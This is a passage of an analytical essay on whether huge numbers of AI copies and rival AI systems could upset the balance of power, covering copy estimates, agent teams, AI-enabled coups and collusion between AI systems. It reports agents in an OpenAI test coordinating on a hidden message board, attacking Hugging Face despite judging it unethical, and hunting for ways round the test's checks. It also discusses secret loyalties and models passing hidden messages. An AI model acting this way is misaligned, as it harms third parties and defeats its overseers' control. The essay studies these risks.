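Both of his inputs were rough. His figure for the computing power needed to run a copy was a tenth of the central estimate in the report he relied on, by Ajeya Cotra. Using her central estimate would give about 30 million copies. His figure for training compute was also far beyond what any company could manage at the time.

Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, made a newer estimate based on OpenAI's actual hardware in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025). It put the output of OpenAI's models at about 19 trillion tokens (the fragments of words that language models read and write) a day. OpenAI then had enough computing power for about 10²⁵ operations a day, so Karnofsky's 10³⁰ operations would have taken it about 270 years.

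The harder step was to convert tokens into workers. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which would make OpenAI's output equal to the work of 80 million people. But GPT-5 typically needed 100,000 to a million tokens for software tasks that take a person an hour. On that basis, the output was equal to the work of 2.4 to 24 million people. Combining the two methods, Epoch AI settled on about 7 million, with a 90% chance that the true number was between 400,000 and 300 million. Dividing the computing power by a common estimate of what a human brain does gives only about 100,000. Most of the uncertainty is therefore about how much computing it takes to match one worker.

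These are counts of what a company could run if it did nothing else, on tasks that AI can already do. OpenAI would have had to stop serving its customers to put 7 million workers on a project of its own. Two forecasts for about 2027 are much larger. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, wrote that the computers used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, though slower machinery and software might hold them up. The *Compute Forecast* from AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo helped write, projects that a leading company will run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human speed on 6% of its computing power. Working day and night, they would do as much thinking in a week as 210 million people working 40 hours each.

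Anthropic reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The company's monitoring covered more than a billion agent decisions that month. If those agents made all of them, each averaged about one every 80 seconds.

| Estimate | Copies | What it counts |
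|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2022 | Several hundred million | Capacity when the first human-level system arrives, around 2036 |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | 7 million (400,000 to 300 million) | OpenAI's capacity in 2025, in human working days |
| Amodei | Millions, at 10 to 100 times human speed | Capacity around 2027 |
| AI 2027 | 1 million, at 50 times human speed | A leading company at the end of 2027, on 6% of its computing power |
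| Anthropic, 2026 | 30,000 | Agents running on one internal platform |

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, has tried to measure how much Anthropic benefits from its own AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main results, from November 2026. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on a set of benchmarks about 1.9 times as fast as before (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought AI had caused most of the acceleration and saw no significant bottleneck ahead. Staff who used the best internal model believed it made them about 12 times as productive.

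If we take those figures at face value, the returns diminished steeply. If progress is proportional to Nᵏ, then 1.9 times the progress from 12 times the effort makes k equal to ln 1.9 / ln 12, or about 0.26. That is within the range of 0.1 to 0.6 that Kortum found for patents. But a few months earlier staff had put the gain at only about six times, which would make k about 0.36, and benchmark scores are not the same thing as discoveries. People also misjudge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR experiment, programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster when the tools had made them 19% slower. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the newer work.

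The supply of computing power also limits the number of copies. The leading developers use less than half of the world's AI computing power, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may take much more of it within a few years. But customers also want computing power, and in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Emberson and Sevilla estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply. And if a system performs best only when it uses 100 times as much computing power on each answer, its owner can run only a hundredth as many copies at that level.

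### A thousand copies of the same idea

A commenter on AISafety.info's article about corporations pointed out that minds working in parallel without communicating gain only from random differences between them. Copies differ less than people do, so they should gain less from working this way.

In the model where a group keeps the best of its members' ideas, adding copies helps less than adding members whose ideas are independent. Suppose the ideas of any two copies have a correlation of r. We can then split the quality of each idea into a part that all the copies share, with variance r, and a part of its own, with variance 1 − r. The shared part is the same in every idea, so the best idea comes from the copy with the best part of its own. That part has a standard deviation of √(1 − r), compared with 1 for independent ideas, so the gain from numbers is multiplied by √(1 − r).

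The best of 1,000 independent ideas is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. If the correlation between the ideas is 0.8, the average falls to 3.24 × √0.2, or 1.45, which is what eight or nine independent minds would achieve.

| Correlation between copies (r) | Independent minds that 1,000 copies are worth | Independent minds that 1,000,000 copies are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
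| 0.5 | 56 | 2,000 |
| 0.8 | 8 or 9 | 41 |
| 0.95 | 2 or 3 | 4 or 5 |

Copies do even worse when they average their estimates, for example to predict an election. If the correlation between any two copies' estimates is r, the variance of the average of n copies is r + (1 − r)/n times the variance of one copy's estimate, which never falls below r times that variance. At a correlation of 0.8, the average of any number of copies is no more accurate than the average of 1.25 independent estimates.

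Copying still helps when the work divides into separate pieces, because a thousand copies can do a thousand workers' worth. It also widens any gap in quality. By the calculation in the last section, 740 independent people can match a typical idea from a mind three standard deviations above them. If a thousand copies of that mind have ideas with a correlation of 0.8, their best idea is about 4.45 standard deviations above the human average, and matching it would take about 230,000 people.

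Nobody knows the right value of r for strategic ideas. The nearest evidence comes from tests with known answers, and it covers different models, not copies of one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if each had picked at random among three wrong options. The errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Shashwat Goel and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve.

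Copies of a single model should resemble each other at least as much when they get the same question. Their owner can reduce r by giving them different instructions, different information or different parts of the problem. People already differ because of their upbringing, training and jobs. A company that relies on copies has to create such differences deliberately, and it may not notice which assumptions all the copies share.

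### What happens when agents work in teams?

Kim, Gu and colleagues compared teams of agents with single agents across 260 combinations of task, model and team structure, giving each the same tools and total computing power. On financial analysis, which divides easily, a team with a coordinator did 80.8% better than one agent. On planning in a game, where each step depends on the ones before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse. On web browsing, a team without a leader did 9.2% better.

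Amdahl's law explains why teams might gain nothing on serial work, but not why they should do so much worse. Kim and colleagues blame the fixed token budget, since agents that use tokens to talk have fewer left for thinking. Each agent also sees only part of the problem. Errors multiplied by a factor of 17.2 when agents worked separately and unchecked, against 4.4 when a coordinator reviewed the work first. Adding agents tended to make results worse once a single agent could succeed more than about 45% of the time. That threshold is only a rough guide, because the paper's statistical model explained little more than a third of the variation in performance.

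The fixed budget makes the comparison fair, but it means the experiment tests dividing a given amount of computing power, not adding more. A company that wanted to use copies against its rivals would do both. Anthropic described such a system in June 2025, a research tool in which a lead agent sends other agents to look things up at the same time. On the company's own test, the team of agents did 90.2% better than a single agent running on the lead agent's model. It also used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Anthropic found that the number of tokens explained most of the differences in performance on a related test, so the team may have done better largely because it used more tokens.

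Teams of AI agents fail in ways that look familiar from human offices. Cemri and colleagues (2025) studied records of agent teams at work and identified 14 types of failure. Some teams had unclear instructions, some had agents that misunderstood or ignored one another, and some never properly checked the result. Larger teams don't solve this. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a paper on agents that write software, cites four earlier studies in which the gains from adding agents levelled off or reversed as teams grew.

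Small teams of AI agents can still outperform people by a wide margin on some problems. In April 2026, Anthropic gave nine Claude agents an open-ended AI safety research problem and a shared forum for their findings, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The agents closed 97% of the performance gap the project targeted, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. The agents worked a total of 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. If the two people worked normal hours, they put in about 80, a tenth as many. But nine agents can work 800 hours in under four days, while two people would need ten weeks. For a rival trying to respond in time, that speed matters more than the result per hour.

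### Do copies act as one party?

Arbital describes hypothetical copies that co-operate perfectly. If this is right, a million copies would be like a firm in which everybody wants the same thing, and rivals could not bribe or frighten any of them into leaving. But copies with the same mind can have different interests. If each copy wants to pass its own test, their goals differ, just as identical twins might compete for the same job.

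Copies might co-operate anyway, because each can expect the others to reason as it does. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to co-operate or cheat. Suppose they each get 3 points if both co-operate and 1 if both cheat, while a player who cheats a co-operator gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. If the other player makes the same choice as you with probability q, you can expect 3q points from co-operating and q + 5(1 − q) from cheating. Co-operating gives the higher expected score when q is above 5/7, or about 71%. The writer Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning "superrational". Many philosophers reject it, because your choice doesn't cause the other player's, and cheating scores higher whatever the other player has decided.

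In experiments, models don't reliably co-operate with themselves. For *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes set up groups in which every agent ran on the same model and could give up some of its resources so that another agent gained twice as much. Groups of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet came to co-operate much more than groups of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Olivia Long and Carter Teplica (2025) found that telling models they were playing against themselves changed how much they co-operated. These models are all old now, and the stakes were only points in a game.

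An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 provides much richer evidence. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a computer security test and meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 of them found a place where they could leave messages for one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that more than 50 agents joined this message board within a few hours, and that by 13 July agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined the attack, even though they recognised that it was outside their task and unethical.

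The agents organised themselves much as people do. One became a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments, about 10% of the board's total while it was active. Recipients often passed parts of their assignments on to other agents. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. The agents adopted words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid interfering with one another, but they still sometimes came into conflict.

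Some agents gave up their own chance of passing the test to get information for the rest, and METR thinks the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. This is the best evidence so far that copies can act as one party. Most of the agents were copies in the strict sense. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to the model GPT-5.6 Sol and most of the rest to a single internal model.

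But agents that all wanted the same thing would not have needed recruiters. The coordinator appointed agents to find others with little budget left and persuade them to sacrifice their runs, sometimes by pressing them hard. One recruiter argued that its target had nothing to lose because it had already spoiled its chances. These agents therefore gave up less than it seems. Many agents also had a practical reason to co-operate, because their tasks were impossible to complete honestly. According to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, so they may have learned to work together there.

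The incident also shows how correlated errors can waste effort. Within hours the agents had a way to produce the answers the test asked for. But they believed the scoring would also check how they had got those answers, and hundreds of them spent days looking for ways round that check. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never set one up. The belief came from a research paper about the test, and more than a thousand agents failed to correct it. METR never saw the agents reach their main goal, and it couldn't tell how much of their co-ordination helped and how much distracted them.

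Activity dropped sharply on 12 July, after many of the agents' runs ended at the same moment, including those of every central coordinator of the attack that METR identified. METR doesn't know why they ended. A human conspiracy rarely loses all its leaders in an instant, but copies that run on the same company's computers can. (METR depended on AI tools to read most of the records and warns that these were often unreliable, so its percentages are estimates.)

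### Staff who can refuse

Human staff restrain their leaders partly because there are many of them. Suppose a ruler needs 100 people to carry out an illegal order, and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing or telling someone. The chance that all 100 go along is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If the ruler replaces 90 of them with obedient machines, the chance that the other ten go along is about 60%. So a ruler can remove most of this check without replacing everyone. In practice, people's decisions influence one another, so one refusal can prompt others, and one person's obedience can make others more likely to obey.

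If all copies of a model decide alike, adding more copies doesn't make a refusal more likely. When the model has a 5% chance of refusing an order, the ruler has a 95% chance of success with a hundred copies or a million. A hundred people who each independently have a 99% chance of keeping a secret will probably let it out, but a hundred copies of a model with the same chance will keep it 99% of the time.

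This could also work against the ruler. If a model reliably refused to help, every copy would refuse, and the ruler couldn't solve the problem by dismissing a few individuals. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have needed, and to refuse to help even if the request comes from Anthropic. In the July incident, most of the agents on the board recognised that the attack was wrong and joined it anyway. That is discouraging, although they were a different company's models and weren't working for a would-be dictator.

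Companies mostly rely on monitoring instead. Anthropic passes every action of its internal agents through an automatic check. In August 2026 the check blocked about one decision in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in total. A second system flags about 100,000 records a week for further automatic review, and people look at about 50 of the most serious, Mint reports. This monitoring may protect the company from an agent that misbehaves, but it doesn't protect other people from the company, as an employee with a conscience sometimes does.

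*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, centres on the argument that even dictators have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers, but a leader with AI systems that could do those jobs would no longer need their consent. The report describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of government or a company could openly build a workforce of AI systems loyal to one person. Someone who helped to train the systems could give them a secret loyalty, and armies and ministries might adopt them without noticing it. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a coup or develop weapons.

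Kokotajlo sees the same danger in the number of copies. He told Rodriguez that "whoever controls all the AIs does not need humans". If a handful of companies each ran a million copies of their one to three best systems, he said, about ten minds would decide almost everything. He added that nobody yet knows how to choose the values those minds would have, so a ruler who relied on them might not stay in charge.

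The argument is strongest for office work, where AI agents already do a good deal of the work. It is much weaker for soldiers, police officers, electricians and the people who build and guard data centres, because replacing them would take large numbers of capable robots or armed drones. Without those, a ruler with a million loyal copies still depends on people who can refuse. But the copies might reduce the number of people the ruler needs, and help the ruler watch them more closely and pick those least likely to object.

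Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train their systems to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders audit the systems for secret loyalties, and give several independent bodies access to the most capable ones. Whoever controls the training could later remove the refusal. A government that had already replaced its officials with AI systems could order the developer to do this, and few people would be left inside the government to object.

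## Would rival AI systems restore parity?

Better minds and cheap copies upset parity only between those who have them and those who don't. If several companies or governments ran similar numbers of AIs of about the same quality, each could use its own to anticipate the others' plans, spot their intrusions and match their inventions. Premises 3 and 4 would then hold again, with machines doing the thinking that staff do now. On her blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra compares this with the police needing cars to catch criminals in cars. Software developers already need AI to find security holes as fast as other people's AI can.

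Rival AI systems could restore parity only if the rivals are close in capability and stay close even if AI makes progress much faster. Their systems also have to keep working against one another instead of joining forces.

### How close are the leaders?

The top developers are very close in capability. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and that no model since has led for much more than three months. The lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and a model typically led for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

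Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs a competing index, found something similar in July 2026. The top three models on its index came from different companies and scored within three points of one another. Until June only Anthropic and OpenAI had a model that scored 51 or more, and six weeks later six companies did.

Companies without a leading model of their own, and most governments, depend more on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run because their developers publish the numbers that make them work. To measure how far these models lag, Epoch AI took the best one available on each day from January to May 2026 and found the last date on which the leading model was not clearly better than it. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model has to score higher than the older leader and not just come close.

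Six months may be an underestimate. The average gap was eight points on the index, and Epoch AI found that the leading score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. At that pace, gaining eight points takes nearly seven months.

Open models are also further behind in some fields than others. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested their computer security skills and put the best one four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for earlier models. CAISI, an American government centre that evaluates AI, judged the same model significantly less capable than the strongest closed American ones. Newer figures from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* are at the upper end of AISI's range.

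| Who is behind | Field | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open models, January to May 2026 | Many tests combined | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test | Epoch AI |
| Open models, mid-2026 | Computer security | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Open models, October 2026 | Computer security | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Open models, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
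| Chinese models, since 2023 | Many tests combined | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 | Epoch AI |

These figures probably understate the gaps. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder at raising public scores. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that private tests may overstate the gap, because the outside companies that host open models for these tests may run them badly.

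The other problem is that companies don't always release their best models. Among the models the public can see, the leader stays ahead for seven weeks. But a company that meant to use AI against its rivals might keep its best system to itself, and nobody outside the company could measure that lead.

### What is a lead of four months worth?

A lead in time becomes a ratio once we know how fast the thing in question grows. If it doubles every D months, an actor that is L months ahead has

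2^(L/D)

times as much as the follower. This assumes that the follower is on the same path and simply arrives later.

| How fast the quantity grows | Ratio with a 4-month lead | Ratio with a 7-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 3% a year, like an ordinary economy | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| Doubles every year | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Doubles every 4 months | 2 | 3.4 |
| Doubles every month | 16 | 128 |

A country four months ahead of its neighbour in ordinary economic growth is 1% richer, which hardly anyone would notice. If productivity doubled every month, a company four months ahead of its rival would be 16 times as productive.

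Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years, and their products are fairly interchangeable. But Cotra expects that if AI greatly speeds up AI research, the same few months' lead will mean a much larger gap in capability. She worries that the leader's system might then be so far ahead that neither human institutions nor rival systems could defend against it.

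The ratio also falls when growth slows. A four-month lead gives a factor of 16 during a burst of monthly doublings, but only 1.3 once doubling takes a year again. So parity returns after the burst unless the leader uses its temporary advantage to gain a permanent one.

The formula does not work on the index scores themselves, because the index, like IQ, has no meaningful zero. Epoch AI calls a score on its own "an abstract number" and translates it into expected results on particular tests. A few extra points turn mostly wrong answers into mostly right ones on some tests but change little on others.

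A high test score is also not the same as power. A company with a slightly worse model and ten times as many computers could get far more work done than the one at the top of the index. GPT-4's year in front is the longest lead on record. That lead helped make OpenAI famous and rich, but it did not give the company the power to stop Anthropic from overtaking it in February 2024. Progress was slower then, though, and GPT-4 could do little research by itself, so its year in front is weak evidence about a lead held during the kind of burst Cotra has in mind.

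### Why didn't the biggest always win?

In *Balance of power*, an essay from December 2025, Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gives a general explanation of why leads used to stay small. He begins with economies of scale. Suppose one actor has twice the resources of another. If size gave no advantage, both would grow by the same percentage and the ratio would stay at two. But if larger actors use their resources slightly better, the ratio might be 2.02 a year later. If this continues for long enough, the largest actor ends up with nearly everything.

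This hasn't happened, which Buterin attributes to the inefficiency of large organisations and the diffusion of knowledge. Knowledge spreads, for example, when poor countries learn from the rich ones they trade with, or when competitors take products apart to see how they work.

He thinks technology is weakening both. Automation lets a few people do what used to take thousands, so a giant organisation no longer needs a giant bureaucracy. And companies can now sell access to a product without letting customers change it or find out how it works. Someone who bought a steam engine could take it apart, but someone who pays for an AI model over the internet sees only its answers.

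How much this matters depends on the pace. A ratio that rises from 2 to 2.02 in a year is growing by 1%, and at that rate it takes about 70 years to double. That leaves plenty of time for diffusion, which doesn't have to be strong, since copying only has to add one percentage point to the smaller actor's annual growth to hold the ratio at two. If everything happened ten times as fast, the ratio would double in seven years. At a hundred times the speed, it would double in about eight months, and the smaller actor would have to copy a hundred times as fast to hold the ratio at two.

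Inefficiency and diffusion probably weren't equally important in keeping organisations in check. The evidence on firm sizes and hierarchies suggests that inefficiency may never have held the largest organisations back very much. If diffusion was the main check, closed products threaten parity more than automation does.

But rivals can still learn to copy closed products. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the report on AI-enabled coups, gives examples in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, it published a graph showing that performance improved with more computing power. Davidson thinks the graph alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. Competitors can also train their own models on the output of a model they pay to use, and nobody can realistically stop another country from obtaining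 a phone or a robot and taking it apart.

Buterin's remedy is to spread technology on purpose. He points to rules that already do this in a small way, such as the European Union's requirement that phones use a standard charging socket, and bans on contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. He also likes "adversarial interoperability", building things that work with a dominant company's product without its permission.

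Cotra's proposal is narrower. She would require AI companies to sell outsiders any model they use internally, and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with an independent body checking both. The first rule would stop a company from keeping its best system to itself. But, as Buterin's argument implies, customers who can use a model still can't build one, so the company could raise the price or cut a customer off.

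Spreading technology also spreads the means to do harm. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but users had not yet received them. Buterin accepts that a world with many powerful actors is dangerous in its own way, and wants to make it safer by developing technology that helps defenders more than attackers.

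### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Davidson asks what happens when the slope is steep, rather than gentle as in Buterin's example. He calls his essay speculative and says he holds its conclusions lightly.

Today's economies grow roughly exponentially. If two countries both double every 30 years, an economy eight times as large as another stays eight times as large. Davidson thinks this could change with artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI and robots that can do both the thinking and the physical work that people do. At present a country can't turn extra output directly into extra workers. With AGI it could, and the new workers would produce more output, which would pay for still more workers. The growth rate itself would then rise as the economy got bigger. (He notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.)

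The simplest version makes the growth rate proportional to the size of the economy, Y:

dY/dt = kY², which gives Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the size at the start. We can put Buterin's numbers into it. Let the smaller economy have 1 unit and grow by 1% a year at first, so that k is 0.01. The larger has 2 units and therefore starts at 2% a year. After one year the ratio is 2.02, just as in Buterin's example. But it reaches 4 after 33 years instead of 70, because the leader's growth rate keeps pulling away. After 50 years the formula gives the larger economy infinite output, when the smaller one has only doubled.

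No real economy can do that, so the formula must fail at some point. But a modest lead becomes overwhelming before the follower has got very far. In practice, output would have to double at least every couple of years for one country to pull far ahead of all the others, and Davidson finds it plausible that it could eventually double in weeks.

His essay then considers the objection that countries trade and so grow as blocs. The United States has about a quarter of the world economy, and the other three-quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of the world's output before it can stop trading with the rest and still outgrow them. The United States could plausibly reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson reckons a similar rise would give the United States about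 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

No country makes everything it needs. The most advanced chips depend on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Davidson thinks a leading country could withstand cutting itself off from the others. If a sudden break cut every country's output to a third, the leader would still produce more than half of the world's total, and economies that double within a year or less would soon recover. Threatening a break might also be enough to win the leader better terms.

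Davidson takes the spread of technology to other countries much more seriously. An American AI company would make most of its money by working with things that exist elsewhere, such as German factories and workers. The AI would tell the workers how to build better robots, and those robots would then be in Germany. Several American companies would compete for this business. To stop it, the American government would have to block sales that make its own country richer, against the wishes of its own firms. Davidson concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a determined and well-organised effort to keep its technology at home. He thinks a group of allies would be most likely to do this, by extending today's limits on AI chip exports to authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power might also try.

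A bloc might also hesitate to shut others out because some of its own members could be shut out next. If 100 people had equal shares of the economy, any 51 of them could trade only with one another and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Davidson doubts that this risk would stop a single country, because its government could prevent part of it from breaking away.

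### Does copying speed up too?

The main disagreement is whether diffusion speeds up when progress does. In the LessWrong comments on Davidson's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a critic who had worked on the AI 2027 scenario argued that people copy at a human pace. If a country were progressing at 100 times the normal speed, its competitors would still need months or years to reverse-engineer a new product, which would be obsolete by then. The critic added that spying would stop working too, because no human would know the secrets.

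Davidson replied that copying starts with more clues than inventing, so if AI speeds up invention 100 times, it should speed up copying at least as much. He and his critic then realised that the critic had been imagining an AI-rich country facing people without comparable AI, while Davidson had assumed that both sides had similar systems. Each was right about his own case, so whether one country could outgrow the world depends largely on how far behind the followers' AI is.

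Davidson estimated that if progress went as in AI 2027, a six-month lead would give the leader about a million times the follower's effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips. He compared this to having perhaps 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast and much cleverer. Such a lead implies that effective computing power doubles about every nine days. On those assumptions, he agreed that German companies relying on second-best AI would probably be too slow to catch up, at least until the burst of progress ended.

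The critic also argued that six months at 100 times the usual speed is like 50 years of ordinary progress, and that an army from 50 years in the future would beat a much larger one. A typical model now tops Epoch AI's index for seven weeks, which by the same arithmetic would be worth about 13 years. A 50-year lead would very likely be decisive, while a 13-year lead would be serious but not obviously decisive. So if the burst were really that fast, the leading American companies might still be able to check one another, but the average Chinese developer, seven months behind, could not check them.

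Such a burst might not happen. In a piece summarised in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), JS Denain and Anson Ho complain that people who make bold predictions about life after automated research often consider only how capable AI will become, and give little serious thought to how hard the predicted technologies are to build. If factories, mines and power stations take years to build, followers have that time to catch up.

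### Could a single company do it?

Davidson thinks a company is less likely to do this than a country, but finds it "strikingly plausible". In his critic's scenario, the company would sell drugs, software and entertainment designed by its AI, and spend the money on raw materials and labour to build robots and factories that could build more robots and factories. Once they could multiply without outside help, the company would no longer need its customers' money.

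Suppliers might not cooperate. ASML could ask for most of the profit from any improved chip machine, or wait six months and deal with a competitor. The critic answered that a far more capable AI could hack ASML, buy it, or bribe its employees and suppliers. Davidson agreed that such methods might work but still thought that other companies could have a lot of bargaining power and that governments could tax factories on their territory.

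Davidson also sets aside whether other countries would use force to stop the leader. This is a large omission when the leader is a company, because its computers are inside some state's borders and soldiers could occupy the building while its robots were still few. Cotra thinks this protection could fail. The police and the army might come to rely on the company's AI, which might be secretly loyal to its chief executive. Or the company might keep its best systems private and use them to develop weapons that threatened even the American military. In either case, the government would have to notice too late. Until then, an AI company's directors would be subject to the courts, as the East India Company's were.

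### Who would be equal to whom?

If diffusion works and several companies and states stay level with one another, everyone else would still be about as far below them as Hume's imagined species was below humans. Hart described a similar arrangement, in which rival strong men are at peace with each other while the weak submit to them.

A blogger who writes as Bayesian Investor made the point in 2022 with other comparisons. A better balance of power among humans does little for chimpanzees. Cats have done well at getting people to feed them and pay for their medical care, but people also agree among themselves that cats should be spayed, and cats have no part in that discussion. The blogger was reviewing *Gaming the Future*, a Foresight Institute book that expresses hope that a variety of AI systems will reproduce the checks and balances of the American constitution. The blogger observed that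 those checks work because politicians can collude only to a limited extent.

People could still benefit from competition between more powerful parties. Citizens who are no match for a large company gain when two such companies compete for their business, and small states have survived by playing large ones off against each other. But the weaker side gains only while it has something to offer, such as money, votes, land or labour. Davidson's German factory owners would do well if several AI companies bid against each other, but badly if there were only one.

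All of this takes for granted that the machines do what their owners want. If they don't, the balance is between the machines.

### Would rival systems make a deal?

Yudkowsky and Soares expect that rival AI systems would not restore parity. In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, part of the online material for their book, they compare the situation to a city of sociopaths governed by a few children. At first the sociopaths fight each other, which suits the children. The children also use a chest of treasure to reward anyone who reports a plot. This works only until the sociopaths can take the chest.

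Yudkowsky and Soares think AI systems would have the strongest incentive to collude just when people most needed their help. If humans used untrustworthy AI systems to work out how to build a trustworthy superintelligence, success would permanently end those systems' chances of taking control, so they would look especially hard for a way to share the world among themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares add that today's models can already pass each other hidden messages, even when developers trained them separately. Cotra similarly fears that if the AI systems running the American and Chinese militaries both had goals their governments didn't intend, they might help each other push both governments aside, even though their goals differed.

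Suppose two equally strong systems both want resources worth 100, and a fight would destroy a fifth of their value. Each has an even chance of winning the remaining 80, so fighting is worth 40 to each on average. Splitting the resources peacefully gives each of them 50, so both do better by making a deal.

If two rival AI systems bargain over how to divide 100 units, people get nothing unless they can damage or withhold some of the total. If people could destroy 30 units whenever a deal left them out, the systems would do better to offer them anything up to 30. What people received would depend on how much they could still damage or withhold, however evenly matched the two systems were.

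But either system might cheat. Suppose a system that breaks the agreement by surprise leaves its partner with only 10. If each thinks the other will cheat with probability c, keeping the agreement is worth 50(1 − c) + 10c, or 50 − 40c. That is better than the 40 from fighting only when c is below a quarter. It is unclear whether rival systems could trust each other that much with no court to enforce the agreement.

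Yudkowsky has suggested that rival AI systems could collude by reading one another's code and agreeing to adopt a single shared set of goals. The blogger Bayesian Investor sees two obstacles. An AI system's goals may not be written down anywhere as a formula that it could show to another system or merge with that system's goals, and a system that shows its code can't easily prove that it is running that code. The blogger also expects systems at about the human level to be fairly poor at colluding, because evolution selected humans heavily for understanding other humans, and nobody is selecting AI systems in the same way to understand one another. This would delay collusion without preventing it. The blogger thinks that once collusion became possible, machines would probably co-operate better with each other than with people, since they could exchange much richer information than words and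 settle an agreement in seconds.

There is little direct evidence on how rival AI systems would behave towards each other. The OpenAI agents that organised themselves in July 2026 were mostly copies of one model working on the same task, which is very different from two systems built by enemies and trained for opposite purposes. Still, rival systems may be more alike than their owners suppose, since models from different companies already tend to make the same mistakes.

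Developers could also make collusion harder. Bayesian Investor discusses ways to do this listed by Eric Drexler, a researcher who argues for building many limited AI services rather than a few all-purpose agents. He would have several different systems propose answers and others criticise them, so that any one critic could expose a deception. He would also give each system only the information its task requires, and no memory of earlier tasks. A system that can't remember earlier agreements and doesn't know who else is involved would have difficulty keeping a bargain.

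Each of these measures has a drawback. An assistant that forgets everything and knows little is less useful, and ordinary developers may not accept that unless many people worry about collusion. Bayesian Investor gave Drexler's ideas a 50% chance of providing enough time to find something more stable.

Relying on rivalry between companies is also awkward because, as Cotra points out, a tighter race leaves developers less room to make their systems safe. The closer the race, the more easily a company could fall behind by handicapping its own system with precautions against colluding with the others.
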